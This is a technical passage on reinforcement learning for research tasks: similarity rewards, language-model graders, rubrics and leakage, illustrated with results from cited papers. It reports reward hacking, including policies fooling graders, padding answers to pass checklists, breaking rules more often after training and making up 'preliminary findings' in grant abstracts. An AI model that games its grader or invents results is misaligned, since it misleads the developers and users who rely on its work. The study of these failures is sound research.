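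Mehta and Chen drop groups with identical rewards from the update. This keeps them from diluting the other groups, but the developer still has to run and grade the attempts. A trial run before training can identify many of the tasks that produce these groups. The starting policy attempts each task eight times, and the developer removes most of the tasks on which all eight attempts get the same score. Some hard tasks should stay, because the policy may learn to solve them after improving on easier ones. But they shouldn't make up most of the task set, because when honest attempts almost never score, most of the reward can go to attempts that fool the grader.

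Scores with many levels, such as a share of rubric items or a similarity from 1 to 10, produce fewer ties, but they can hide a hopeless task. If the policy can't work out the solution from the information it has, its attempts will still receive slightly different scores, perhaps because one sounds more like the reference. GRPO turns even these small, accidental differences into a full-sized update, so the policy trains on noise, which is worse than getting no training signal from the task.

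Filtering for general quality seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with and without selecting the best of three candidates per paper. The plans met 29.7% of rubric items with the selection and 28.8% without it, each with an uncertainty of 0.9 points, so the selection may have had no effect. It had little to remove, since the average quality score of the machine learning goals was already 0.917 out of 1 and rose only to 0.973. The experiment didn't test removing wrong references or hopeless tasks, which could matter more.

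### What the selection rewards

Choosing tasks also means choosing what counts as good research. When several papers in GIANTSBench combined the same two parent papers, He-Yueya and colleagues kept only the most cited one, to favour insights with more impact. Suppose one group proposes a method that becomes fashionable, and another group, working from the same parent papers, finds a flaw that few people notice. Only the method becomes a reference solution, so a policy that predicts the flaw gets a low score. The effect may be small in this dataset, because papers probably don't often share both parents, but it would grow if a developer chose all tasks by citations.

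Publication has a similar effect. Papers mostly report approaches that worked, so a policy trained on them gets few goals where the right conclusion is that the idea fails. This is a serious gap for alignment research, because finding out that a safety method doesn't work can be as valuable as inventing one that does.

Choosing tasks that are easy to grade can also exclude open-ended ones. Yifei and colleagues generated questions and reference answers from survey articles, which summarize the literature on a topic. GPT-4.1-mini rated how much the valid answers to each question could vary, from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded every question rated above 4. This and other filters left 21,400 questions from about 319,000 survey sections. The filter makes sense for a dataset whose answers are graded against fixed criteria, and it avoids the problem of sound alternatives like attempt C in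 the hospital example. But a policy trained on the remaining questions gets little practice with questions that have many good answers, and such questions are common in research.

### Transfer between fields

The evidence suggests that tasks from other fields can partly make up for a shortage of solved tasks in the field of interest.

He-Yueya and colleagues trained only on papers about language processing, yet similarity scores rose in all 16 fields they tested. The gain was 1.0 point in language processing, 0.8 in economics, 1.3 in physics and 1.5 in quantitative biology. They conclude that the policy learned a general way of combining ideas. It may also have learned the style of the references, since the same two models produced them for every field. Style can't explain the whole gain, because supervised fine-tuning teaches it too and raised the scores far less.

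Goel and colleagues trained a separate 30-billion-parameter policy on each of their three collections. The table gives the percentage of rubric items that the plans met, averaged over three graders.

| Training goals | Machine learning test | arXiv test | Medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 27.3 | 39.6 |
| Machine learning | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| arXiv | – | 30.6 | 40.9 |
| Medical | 29.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 |

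One cell is empty because the published scores there are identical to the arXiv scores for all three graders, which looks like a copying error.

The policy trained on medical goals did better on arXiv goals than the one trained on arXiv goals. Goel and colleagues suspect that arXiv papers make worse training material because many have not passed peer review. The medical policy also trained for longer, 140 steps instead of 100. The difference is only 1.5 points, and one of the three graders slightly preferred the arXiv policy, so this is weak evidence that medical papers are better. It is more likely that most of the gain on arXiv goals didn't depend on the field. The field mattered more for performance on medical goals, where training on medical goals added 5.4 points and training on the other collections added less than 2.

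The skills that transfer may be fairly general, such as being thorough and specific. Mehta and Chen found that transfer can also be one-sided. Their policy trained on questions about documents improved by 8.0 points on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks in business software, but the share of tasks in which it broke a rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. A policy trained on tasks that penalized forbidden changes broke rules less often than before training. Transfer can also fail between similar tests. Training on programming tasks added 5.2 points on one version of a software engineering benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, and nothing on another, SWE-bench Verified.

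### Leakage and date splits

A policy can score well without solving the task if the solution leaks to it, for example through the task description. *PaperGym* reports that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets follow from the question alone, so a policy can earn part of the reward by paraphrasing the question. Its pipeline lowers the share to 3.7% by writing the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experiments. Some criteria that repeat the question's requirements are still useful, because policies do ignore stated requirements, as the one that copied reference solutions did.

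Training and test tasks can also overlap. In GIANTSBench, a test task can share one parent with a training task, so He-Yueya and colleagues repeated the test on the 5,294 tasks whose parents were both new. The gain was 1.24 points, about the same as the 1.22 on the full test, so the overlap didn't inflate the result.

The hardest leak to rule out is through the policy's original training data, which may include the papers used as tests. Gupta and Joshi describe how this can mislead. Given 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test, a Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Training the Qwen model with random rewards raised its score on this test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on a newer competition. Researchers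 still disagree about how much of that gain is due to memory. Even so, an improvement on a test older than the model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

The two paper-based datasets differ in how well they guard against this. Goel and colleagues' arXiv test consists of 1,496 papers from August and September 2025, after the release of the policy they trained, so the policy can't have memorized them. Training still improved its plans for these papers. Their machine learning test uses papers from 2024 and early 2025, which the policy may have seen, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for the medical set.

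GIANTSBench puts papers from before July 2023 in the training set and later ones in the test set. He-Yueya and colleagues argue that the gains therefore don't come from memorizing the training set. That holds for their own training examples, but their policy started from Qwen3-4B, which was released in 2025 and could have been trained on papers from the two years after the split. Some test papers may also have first appeared before July 2023, because the collection dates papers by their latest arXiv update. If the split uses those dates, a paper first posted in 2022 and revised in late 2023 would be in the test set.

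Memory probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since the starting model had the same memory and scored much lower. But reinforcement learning could have made the policy better at recalling papers it had seen. The test set runs to January 2026, so the gain could be measured separately on papers first posted after Qwen3-4B's release. If it is just as large on those papers, recall can't be the explanation.

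## Scoring closeness to the whole solution

Once each task has a reference solution, the developer has to choose a similarity measure. GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so the measure has to rank those attempts correctly but doesn't have to score their overall quality accurately. Ranking them is hard because they often share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

### Counting shared words

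The oldest measures count the words that two texts have in common. If an attempt has $|a|$ words, the reference has $|r|$ words and $m$ words match, the usual form of ROUGE-1 is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{|a| + |r|}$$

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BLEU takes the share $p_k$ of the attempt's $k$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines the shares for lengths 1 to $n$:

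$$\text{BLEU-}n = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

The factor $BP$ is 1 if the attempt is longer than the reference and $e^{1-|r|/|a|}$ otherwise, so a policy can't score well by writing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference.

Suppose the expert's solution in the hospital example is "The classifier learned to recognize the scanner; rebalance the data by scanner and retrain the classifier." The table gives each attempt's ROUGE-1 score and the advantage GRPO would compute from it.

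| Attempt | Text | ROUGE-1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The classifier picks up the signature of the imaging device instead of the disease; even out the devices among sick and healthy cases and retrain. | 0.34 | −0.1 |
| B | Rebalancing the data by scanner cannot help the classifier; the new scanner takes poor images, so replace the scanner. | 0.51 | +1.7 |
| C | Image the same patients on both machines and see whether the classifier changes its verdict. | 0.26 | −0.9 |
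| D | The data probably differ between the hospitals, and more analysis would help. | 0.29 | −0.6 |

B comes first although it rejects the expert's remedy, and the empty answer D scores higher than the sound test C. Ignoring common words such as "the" wouldn't fix A's low score, because A shares only "classifier" and "retrain" with the reference. BLEU-4 is even worse, because only B shares a four-word sequence with the reference ("the data by scanner"), so the other three score zero. These short sentences exaggerate the problem, but longer texts have it too.

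*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo et al., 2026) describes the same weakness in scoring peer reviews. A review gets no credit for "inadequate" where the human reviewer wrote "insufficient", but it scores well if it uses the human's words to argue the opposite.

Their results support word overlap more than this argument suggests. Five AI systems wrote replies to peer reviews, and annotators compared the replies with those the papers' authors had written. ROUGE-1 ranked the systems in the same order as the annotators did. But those scores are averages over many replies, so errors on single replies can cancel out, which makes ranking systems much easier than ranking eight attempts by one policy at one task.

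Word overlap is safer with short texts that leave little choice of wording. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026), a model read an answer and guessed the instruction behind it. The answer's score was the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. Across 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters, this method picked the best of four answers 34.5% of the time. Direct ratings by the same models did so 17.3% of the time, below the 25% expected from picking at random. The method needs no reference solution, but it worked best at detecting off-topic answers, and A, B and C are all on topic.

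### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word or a text, so that similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

A developer can compute one embedding for each whole text and compare the embeddings. BERTScore instead computes an embedding for every word in its context and matches each word with the closest one in the other text. The average similarity of these matches over the reference's words is the recall score, the average over the attempt's words is the precision score, and BERTScore combines the two.

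This helps A, because "device" is now close to "scanner". It does less to correct B's score, because an embedding captures a text's topic better than its claims. B is about scanners, rebalancing and a classifier, so it would probably score about as well as A, while C would lose points for proposing a different procedure.

Part of the problem is that the model encodes the two texts separately, so when it compresses one, the details it keeps can't depend on the other. A *cross-encoder* avoids this by processing both texts together.

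### Small models trained to compare texts

PrefBERT is a cross-encoder with only 150 million parameters, which makes it cheap to run on every attempt. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained it on 19,000 examples, each with a reference answer, another answer and a rating $s$ from 1 to 5 of the second answer against the first. The model turns the pair of texts into a list of numbers $h$ and predicts

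$$\hat{r} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{r}$ and the rescaled rating $(s-1)/4$.

Li and colleagues then used different measures as the reward in otherwise identical GRPO runs. The tasks were everyday questions and writing instructions, with answers averaging 185 words. GPT-4 rated the trained policies' answers from 1 to 5.

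| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 3-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Copying the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore as reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT as reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model without a reference | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both policies worse. With PrefBERT, both improved, and the larger one beat the 3.69 scored by an untrained model with 7 billion parameters. A reward model 20 times PrefBERT's size did equally well without a reference, so the experiment doesn't show that the reference was necessary. However, human evaluators found the policies trained with the larger reward model wordy, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favoured them for their length.

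PrefBERT was trained on ratings of everyday answers and is too small to hold much knowledge of medical imaging. It might detect that B contradicts the reference, but it has hardly any basis for judging C's test.

Su and colleagues used a larger model, POLAR-7B, to train a 30-billion-parameter policy to write peer reviews. POLAR's own training taught it to tell whether two texts come from the same source or from different ones. Given a human review as the reference, it produces a score $s$ for how much the policy's review resembles it, and the reward is

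$$r = 2\tanh\left(\frac{s}{10}\right)$$

$\tanh$ flattens at both ends, so a rise in $s$ from 0 to 10 adds 1.5 to the reward, while one from 10 to 20 adds only 0.4. Other rewards covered the review's format, its use of a search tool and its citations.

Training brought the policy's reviews much closer to the references, raising its average POLAR score from −2.36 to −0.91, but didn't make them clearly better. Annotators preferred its reviews to the human ones in 85% of comparisons, up from 80% before training, but there may have been only about 20 comparisons per system, since all the published percentages are multiples of five. They preferred GPT-5.2's reviews to the human ones in 90% of comparisons, even though its POLAR score was lower, at −2.05.

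The more basic problem is that annotators preferred the untrained policy's reviews to the references. They may have been swayed by polish, and a blunt human review can contain the one criticism that matters. But if the references are worse than the policy's attempts, rewarding closeness to them trains the policy to write worse reviews. A developer can check for this before training by having experts compare some references with the starting policy's attempts, without telling them which is which.

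### The policy's own probability of the expert's answer

A developer can measure the probability the policy assigns to the expert's answer after its own reasoning, instead of comparing two texts. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of this method, called VeriFree, from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose the policy $\pi$ receives a task $x$, writes some reasoning $z$ and then gives an answer $y$. Only the reference answer $y^*$ is correct, so the reward is 1 if $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, the expected reward is

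$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

because every term except the one for $y^*$ is zero. The policy's probability of writing the reference answer is therefore already the expected reward, and no grader is necessary. Training maximizes its average over the reasoning that the policy produces:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

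Differentiating $J$ with the product rule gives the direction of the update:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The first gradient makes reasoning more probable in proportion to how probable the expert's answer is after it. The second is supervised fine-tuning on that answer, weighted by the same probability. The weight matters when the reasoning is wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' example, where the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the correct answer is 6. VeriFree gives this case little weight because "6" is improbable after that reasoning. Two earlier methods always give the second gradient full weight, so they would train the policy to write "6" after reasoning that ends with 7.

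VeriFree's reward is also less noisy than one from sampling an answer and grading it. If some reasoning leads to the right answer 30% of the time, ordinary training gives it a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the answer sampled, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time.

Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, an 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate grader. The two methods tied for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

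All the reference answers in that training set were shorter than seven tokens, but research solutions are much longer. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the policy that had practised copying research plans gave a typical token a probability of 32%. At that rate, a solution of 400 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-198}$. GRPO would rescale these probabilities, but it wouldn't even out the ratios between them. If one attempt's reasoning raises the typical probability from 32% to 33%, the product becomes more than 200,000 times larger, and that attempt gets nearly all the reward.

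*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product with the average probability per token. In the paper's example, an unexpected synonym gives the first of three tokens a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05, while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The product falls to a fifth of its value, but the average falls only from 0.55 to 0.54. *RLPR* also subtracts the average probability that the reference gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. GRPO cancels out any constant subtracted from the whole group, so in GRPO the subtraction matters only when it makes some results negative and they are set to zero.

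Training with the average worked much better than training with the product. On TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 41.4% before training, 55.4% after training with the average and 33.5% after training with the product. But neither experiment used anything like a research plan. In a long solution, small random shifts in the probabilities of stock phrases can outweigh shifts in the probabilities of the few tokens that name the cause of a problem.

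These methods also fit research tasks poorly. The product of a research task is the written plan, but these methods replace the policy's answer with the expert's and score only the reasoning before it. In the hospital example, the reasoning behind A, B and C would make the word "scanner" more probable in the expert's text. The reasoning behind B might also make "rebalance" more probable, but the reasoning behind C would not. B could therefore score higher than C, whatever each finally recommends.

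### Ratings by a language model

The most common choice in the research experiments is to have a large language model read both texts and rate their closeness. Commercial tools offer both model ratings and word-overlap scores. OpenAI's *Graders* guide lists model ratings and the word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE as possible rewards, and Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* guide includes both types. Developers can't count on the OpenAI service for new projects, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says that even active customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

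The grader's instructions strongly affect what the policy learns. Under a sample prompt in OpenAI's guide, the grader gives 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the meaning is somewhat similar and 0 otherwise. A, B and C could all get 0.5, and the policy would then learn only to avoid D. In the same guide, OpenAI advises developers to use scores that rise gradually as answers improve.

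He-Yueya and colleagues wrote a more detailed grading prompt for GIANTS-4B, the model they trained to predict a paper's main idea from two earlier papers. The grader compares the mechanism, causal logic and main contribution of the predicted and actual ideas. A shared topic alone earns 3 or 4 points. A partial match that lacks a core mechanism earns 5 or 6, and a strong match with minor differences earns 7 or 8. Only the same idea, with the same mechanism and assumptions, earns a 10.

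This rating was the only reward. During training, the policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote eight attempts per task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each one. With 64 tasks in each of 400 steps, the run required about 205,000 ratings. A small penalty discouraged the policy from drifting far from the starting model. For the final test, He-Yueya and colleagues used a different grader, Gemini 3 Pro, so that the policy couldn't score well just by exploiting the first grader's quirks.

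| Model | Average similarity, all test tasks | Tasks with two new parent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.75 | 4.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| GIANTS-4B | 5.97 | 6.11 |

GIANTS-4B scored 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the full test and 34% higher on tasks where both parent papers were new. Percentages are a little misleading because the scale starts at 1, so the gain of about 1.5 points is easier to interpret. On the grader's scale, Gemini 3 Pro's average output shared the topic or did slightly better, while GIANTS-4B's was a partial match that still lacked something central.

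The gain doesn't seem to depend on one grader. GIANTS-4B also came first, by a smaller margin, when the grader was Qwen3-14B, which comes from a different developer than the Gemini graders. It also stayed ahead when only each model's best of several attempts counted. In that comparison, a model of the same size that Tong and colleagues had trained to propose ideas likely to attract citations did much worse, even when given both parent papers, which suggests that predicting what researchers did next is a different skill from proposing ideas that sound influential.

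The low scores of the Gemini models are harder to interpret. He-Yueya and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't automatically better at this task. But the prompt also includes instructions to mark down any statement that "proposes a new framework/direction", and to treat a reasonable extension of the idea as a different idea. A strong model that proposes good directions of its own would lose points for them. We can't tell from the similarity score how often this happened.

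In the hospital example, a grader that followed this prompt might give A an 8, B a 4, C a 5 and D a 1. The advantages would be +1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and −1.4. These scores are clearly better than those from word overlap, since A is now first and C is ahead of B. But C's score is still much closer to B's than to A's.

### A grader trained alongside the policy

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents Reinforced Adversarial Learning, a method in which the grader sees a task and one answer and estimates the probability that the answer came from the expert collection rather than from the policy. That probability is the reward, except that badly formatted answers get zero. The grader trains at the same time as the policy, on expert answers and the policy's latest attempts, so it keeps learning to recognize the policy's answers as they change.

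If the experts write an answer $y$ to task $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$ and the policy writes it with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, a perfect grader's output would be

$$D(x, y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}$$

This is one half when the policy gives an answer exactly as often as the experts do, and lower when the policy gives it more often than they do. The reward therefore discourages the policy from repeating one successful formula.

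Bou and colleagues first tried the method on tasks with a known correct answer, which they used only for testing. The table compares the method with training on an exact check of each answer.

| Task | Reward from exact checks | Reward from the trained grader | Copying the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 85.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
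| Deriving chemical formulas | 67.9% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

The trained grader did at least as well as the exact checks, though its runs were longer. One likely advantage is that it could give different scores to different wrong answers, while an exact check gives them all zero. A larger grader worked better. On the arithmetic puzzles, a grader with 32 billion parameters produced the 87.8%, while one with 1.7 billion produced only 71.8%. Copying worked best on chemical formulas, perhaps because that task requires less reasoning.

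Scientific text can't be checked exactly. In one experiment, the policy had to write a credible abstract for a research paper. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but this wasn't in the prompt. With the trained grader, nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical, and they ended up about as varied as at the start. Bou and colleagues also tried a fixed grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given a real abstract next to each generated one and told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The two graders differed in more than whether they kept learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continued learning.

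In the last experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles. Biomedical scientists saw each abstract next to the real one and tried to pick out the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before training and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. A group of five language models, given the same task, was wrong 35% of the time.

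The policy received only each grant's title. Bou and colleagues noticed that its later abstracts based their hypotheses on "purported preliminary findings", which the policy must have made up. Real grant abstracts often mention earlier results, so made-up ones make an abstract look more authentic. This is a very bad thing for a research model to learn. They suggest giving real results to both the policy and the grader, which would at least let the grader detect invented ones.

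This method could treat C fairly, because the grader doesn't compare it with the expert's solution to the hospital problem. If experts often propose testing the same patients on two machines, C looks like expert work. But the grader also can't check B against the expert's finding, so a confident, well-written diagnosis that blames poor images might look just as expert as the true one.

### Giving credit to sound alternatives

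All the other measures in this section tend to score C lower than it deserves. Comparing the two texts more accurately wouldn't solve this, because C is different from the expert's solution and an accurate measure of closeness has to score it below A. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own task, since the real paper's idea is only one of many possible ideas.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because an attempt that doesn't match the expert's solution may be a good idea that the expert didn't have or didn't publish. GRPO doesn't account for this, and pushes the policy away from low-scoring attempts as strongly as it pushes it towards high-scoring ones.

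One remedy is to collect several reference solutions $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_K$ for each task and score an attempt against the closest:

$$s(a) = \max_k \; \text{similarity}(a, y^*_k)$$

The maximum score across references is better than the average here. If one reference rebalances the data and another tests patients on both machines, averaging would give a higher score to a vague attempt that slightly resembles both than to an attempt that carries out one of them well.

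Some extra references already exist, such as the less-cited papers that He-Yueya and colleagues left out when several papers shared both parents. But for most tasks, someone would have to write them. It takes less work to have experts read a sample of the policy's low-scoring attempts and add the sound ones to the references.

The evidence for this remedy is thin. Zhou and colleagues found that training on a set of equivalent answers to mathematics problems gave slightly better results than training on a single reference answer to the same problems. But the answers in each set were different ways of writing one answer, such as a fraction and a decimal. The benefit could be larger in research, where the alternatives are different ideas, but a handful of references covers a smaller share of the possible solutions there.

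The other remedy is to change what the grader compares. He-Yueya and colleagues' prompt tells the grader to penalize new directions, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can predict a specific paper. A developer who wants good research could drop that rule and have the grader give full credit to equivalent solutions. A lenient grader might also accept B, however. To reduce that risk, the developer can limit the comparison to the part that every correct attempt must agree on, which in the hospital example is the cause of the failure. A and C both attribute it to the scanner's influence on the classifier, while B attributes it to image quality and D gives no cause. The grader would then judge the proposed next step separately, on its merits.

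If the grader can't tell whether an alternative is sound, the developer can leave that attempt out of the update and compute the group's mean and standard deviation from the rest. None of these experiments did this. It would avoid penalizing C just because the expert had a different idea. But it would waste some attempts, and a policy could learn to write proposals that are hard to judge, so the developer would need to track how many attempts are left out.

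## Turning the expert solution into a checklist

A grader that compares two whole texts has to decide which differences matter. With a rubric, the model or person who writes the items makes that decision before training starts. An attempt can then get full marks even if it differs from the expert's solution in every way the items don't cover.

### Writing the items

For their medical experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had a model read each question and its reference answer and write 7 to 20 checklist items. Each item had to make sense to a reader without medical knowledge. The model also labelled every item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). They told the model that the reference answer was ideal "but not necessarily exhaustive" and should be used only as guidance.

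One of the questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates the full requirement as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven items, and the two essential ones require the formula and a dose of about 150. Explaining why the first dose is only partial is classed as important rather than essential.

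The reason for a partial dose applies to any safe answer, but the figure of 150 is specific to the reference solution. A reply that recommended 100 and a new blood test before the next dose would fail an essential item, even if doctors considered it equally safe. A checklist can therefore still restrict the policy to one solution if its items describe that solution too closely.

### Combining the items into a reward

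Suppose a rubric has $k$ items with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the attempt meets item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues' first way of computing the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many items the rubric has. An ordinary answer key is a rubric with a single item, "the final answer is correct".

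The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A reply earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake. The bicarbonate rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so its weights add up to 5.3. A reply that misses only the dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, while one that misses only the optional item scores 0.94.

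Alternatively, the developer can show the grader the whole rubric, with the labels, and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. They found the weighted sum easier to interpret and control, but more brittle, because good weights are hard to choose. With an overall rating, the developer can't see how the grader combined the items, or whether something outside the rubric, such as polished style, affected the rating.

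The labels seem to matter little. The policy scored 37.2% on the HealthBench test with the full rubrics and 38.8% without any labels, a difference too small to mean much. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. This suggests that a developer should worry more about covering everything important than about adjusting how much each item counts. Removing the pitfalls didn't change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls didn't help because a model is bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

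### Scoring a research plan item by item

In their experiment on research plans, Goel and colleagues gave all ten items of a rubric the same weight but made each item hard to satisfy. The grader receives the research goal, the rubric, the reference solution and the policy's plan. A note in the prompt explains that the reference shows only one possible approach and that other design choices are acceptable if they are valid and well supported. The scoring then has five steps:

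1. The grader lists the plan's weaknesses. Goel and colleagues added this step because small graders were too lenient without it.
2. For each item, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven general guidelines. That part must cover the whole item, give specific details, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan.
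3. The grader lists the guidelines that this part violates. The item counts only if the list is empty. If the plan doesn't address the item at all, the grader lists all seven.
4. The score is the number of items that count, divided by ten.
5. The reward is this score, minus 1 if the final plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the tags that should enclose it.

A plan that satisfies 7 of the 10 items therefore gets a reward of 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. Even a perfect plan gets 0 if it exceeds the limit, so it can't score higher than a plan within the limit. The limit doesn't apply to the reasoning the policy writes before the final plan.

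This scoring is strict because one violation fails an item. If the relevant part of a plan had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the seven guidelines, it would pass all of them only 48% of the time.

For example, when the goal is to rewrite tool documentation for language models, one checklist item requires the system to be fully automated. The starting policy proposed an automated pipeline, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the item. GPT-5 rejected it for violating the consistency guideline, because the plan was presented as needing no human annotation but relied on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. Overall, Claude 4 Sonnet counted four of the ten items as satisfied and GPT-5 counted two.

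### Why checklists reward length

A checklist gives credit for what an attempt contains but usually doesn't penalize extra material. Unnecessary words do lower a ROUGE-1 score, because the attempt's length is in the denominator.

Suppose a policy doesn't know what an item requires and simply lists many precautions, each with a 10% chance of satisfying it. With $n$ independent precautions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

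$$1 - 0.9^n$$

This is 41% for 5 precautions and 88% for 20. The policy can raise its score on every item this way without understanding the problem any better. Goel and colleagues give a second reason for the limit, that language models used as graders tend to favour longer texts. They introduced it because training made the plans much longer in their early experiments.

The penalty also changes the update for the other plans in a group. Suppose four plans score 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 before any deduction. GRPO would give the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the second plan is too long, its reward falls to −0.3 and the advantages become +0.9, −1.7, +0.4 and +0.4. The two weaker plans become more probable just because they are short enough. This should rarely have happened at the start of training, because the starting policy followed the required format more than 99% of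 the time.

A word limit doesn't stop a policy from fitting more steps into the same number of words, and the trained policy's plans did become more complicated. The guideline on cost and effort should discourage this, but only if the grader can recognize an unnecessary step.

### What each part of the method contributed

Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy several times, changing part of the method each time. The table gives the share of rubric items that the resulting plans satisfied, as judged by Claude 4 Sonnet.

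| Plans | Size of the grader in training | Items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 12.0% |
| Reference summaries | – | 24.1% |
| Full method | 30 billion | 29.7% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the starting policy | 30 billion | 23.3% |
| Without task-specific items | 30 billion | 20.9% |
| Without the seven guidelines | 30 billion | 19.8% |
| Smaller grader, reference solution shown | 4 billion | 21.7% |
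| Smaller grader, no reference solution | 4 billion | 20.0% |

The last two rows come from shorter runs that kept the drift penalty, so they are comparable with each other but not with the full method.

The full gain required both the items and the guidelines. Without the guidelines, the grader checked only whether the plan addressed each item, and a policy can pass that check by mentioning each item briefly. When strong models compared whole plans without a rubric, they chose the full method's plans over those of the policy trained without guidelines in 69.1% of comparisons.

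Removing the drift penalty added 6.4 points, so much of the gain depended on letting the policy move far from its starting point. That freedom also gives a policy more room to exploit the grader's mistakes. Goel and colleagues read some of the plans and noticed no obvious exploitation. The two figures for the smaller grader each have an uncertainty of 0.8 points, so the reference solution may have helped very little.

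The full method's plans also satisfied more items than the reference summaries did, 29.7% against 24.1%. A reward for similarity to the summaries would have discouraged this, because a copy of the summary would score highest. If the policy then added an important control experiment that the summary had left out, its reward would fall. With a checklist, the same addition can only help, as long as the plan stays within the word limit.

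The summaries were poor accounts of the papers, and the guidelines penalize vagueness, so the policy's higher score doesn't mean it planned better than the researchers.

### Marking schemes for mathematical proofs

Graders of mathematics competitions have long used marking schemes, which are similar to rubrics. A marking scheme divides the points for a proof among its main steps, so an incomplete proof can earn part of the credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models can apply such schemes. They collected 145 competition problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the official solutions to write a marking scheme for each one. Experts then scored 435 proofs by three AI models, each from 0 to 7. They considered about 85% of the marking schemes reasonable and of high quality.

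One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its grading scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three further steps. The last step can use either of two known theorems. Unlike a simple checklist, the scheme also limits a proof that stops after the second step to 3 points and gives no points for merely stating theorems.

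The table shows how far three graders were from the experts' scores on average, depending on the information they had.

| Information given to the grader | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
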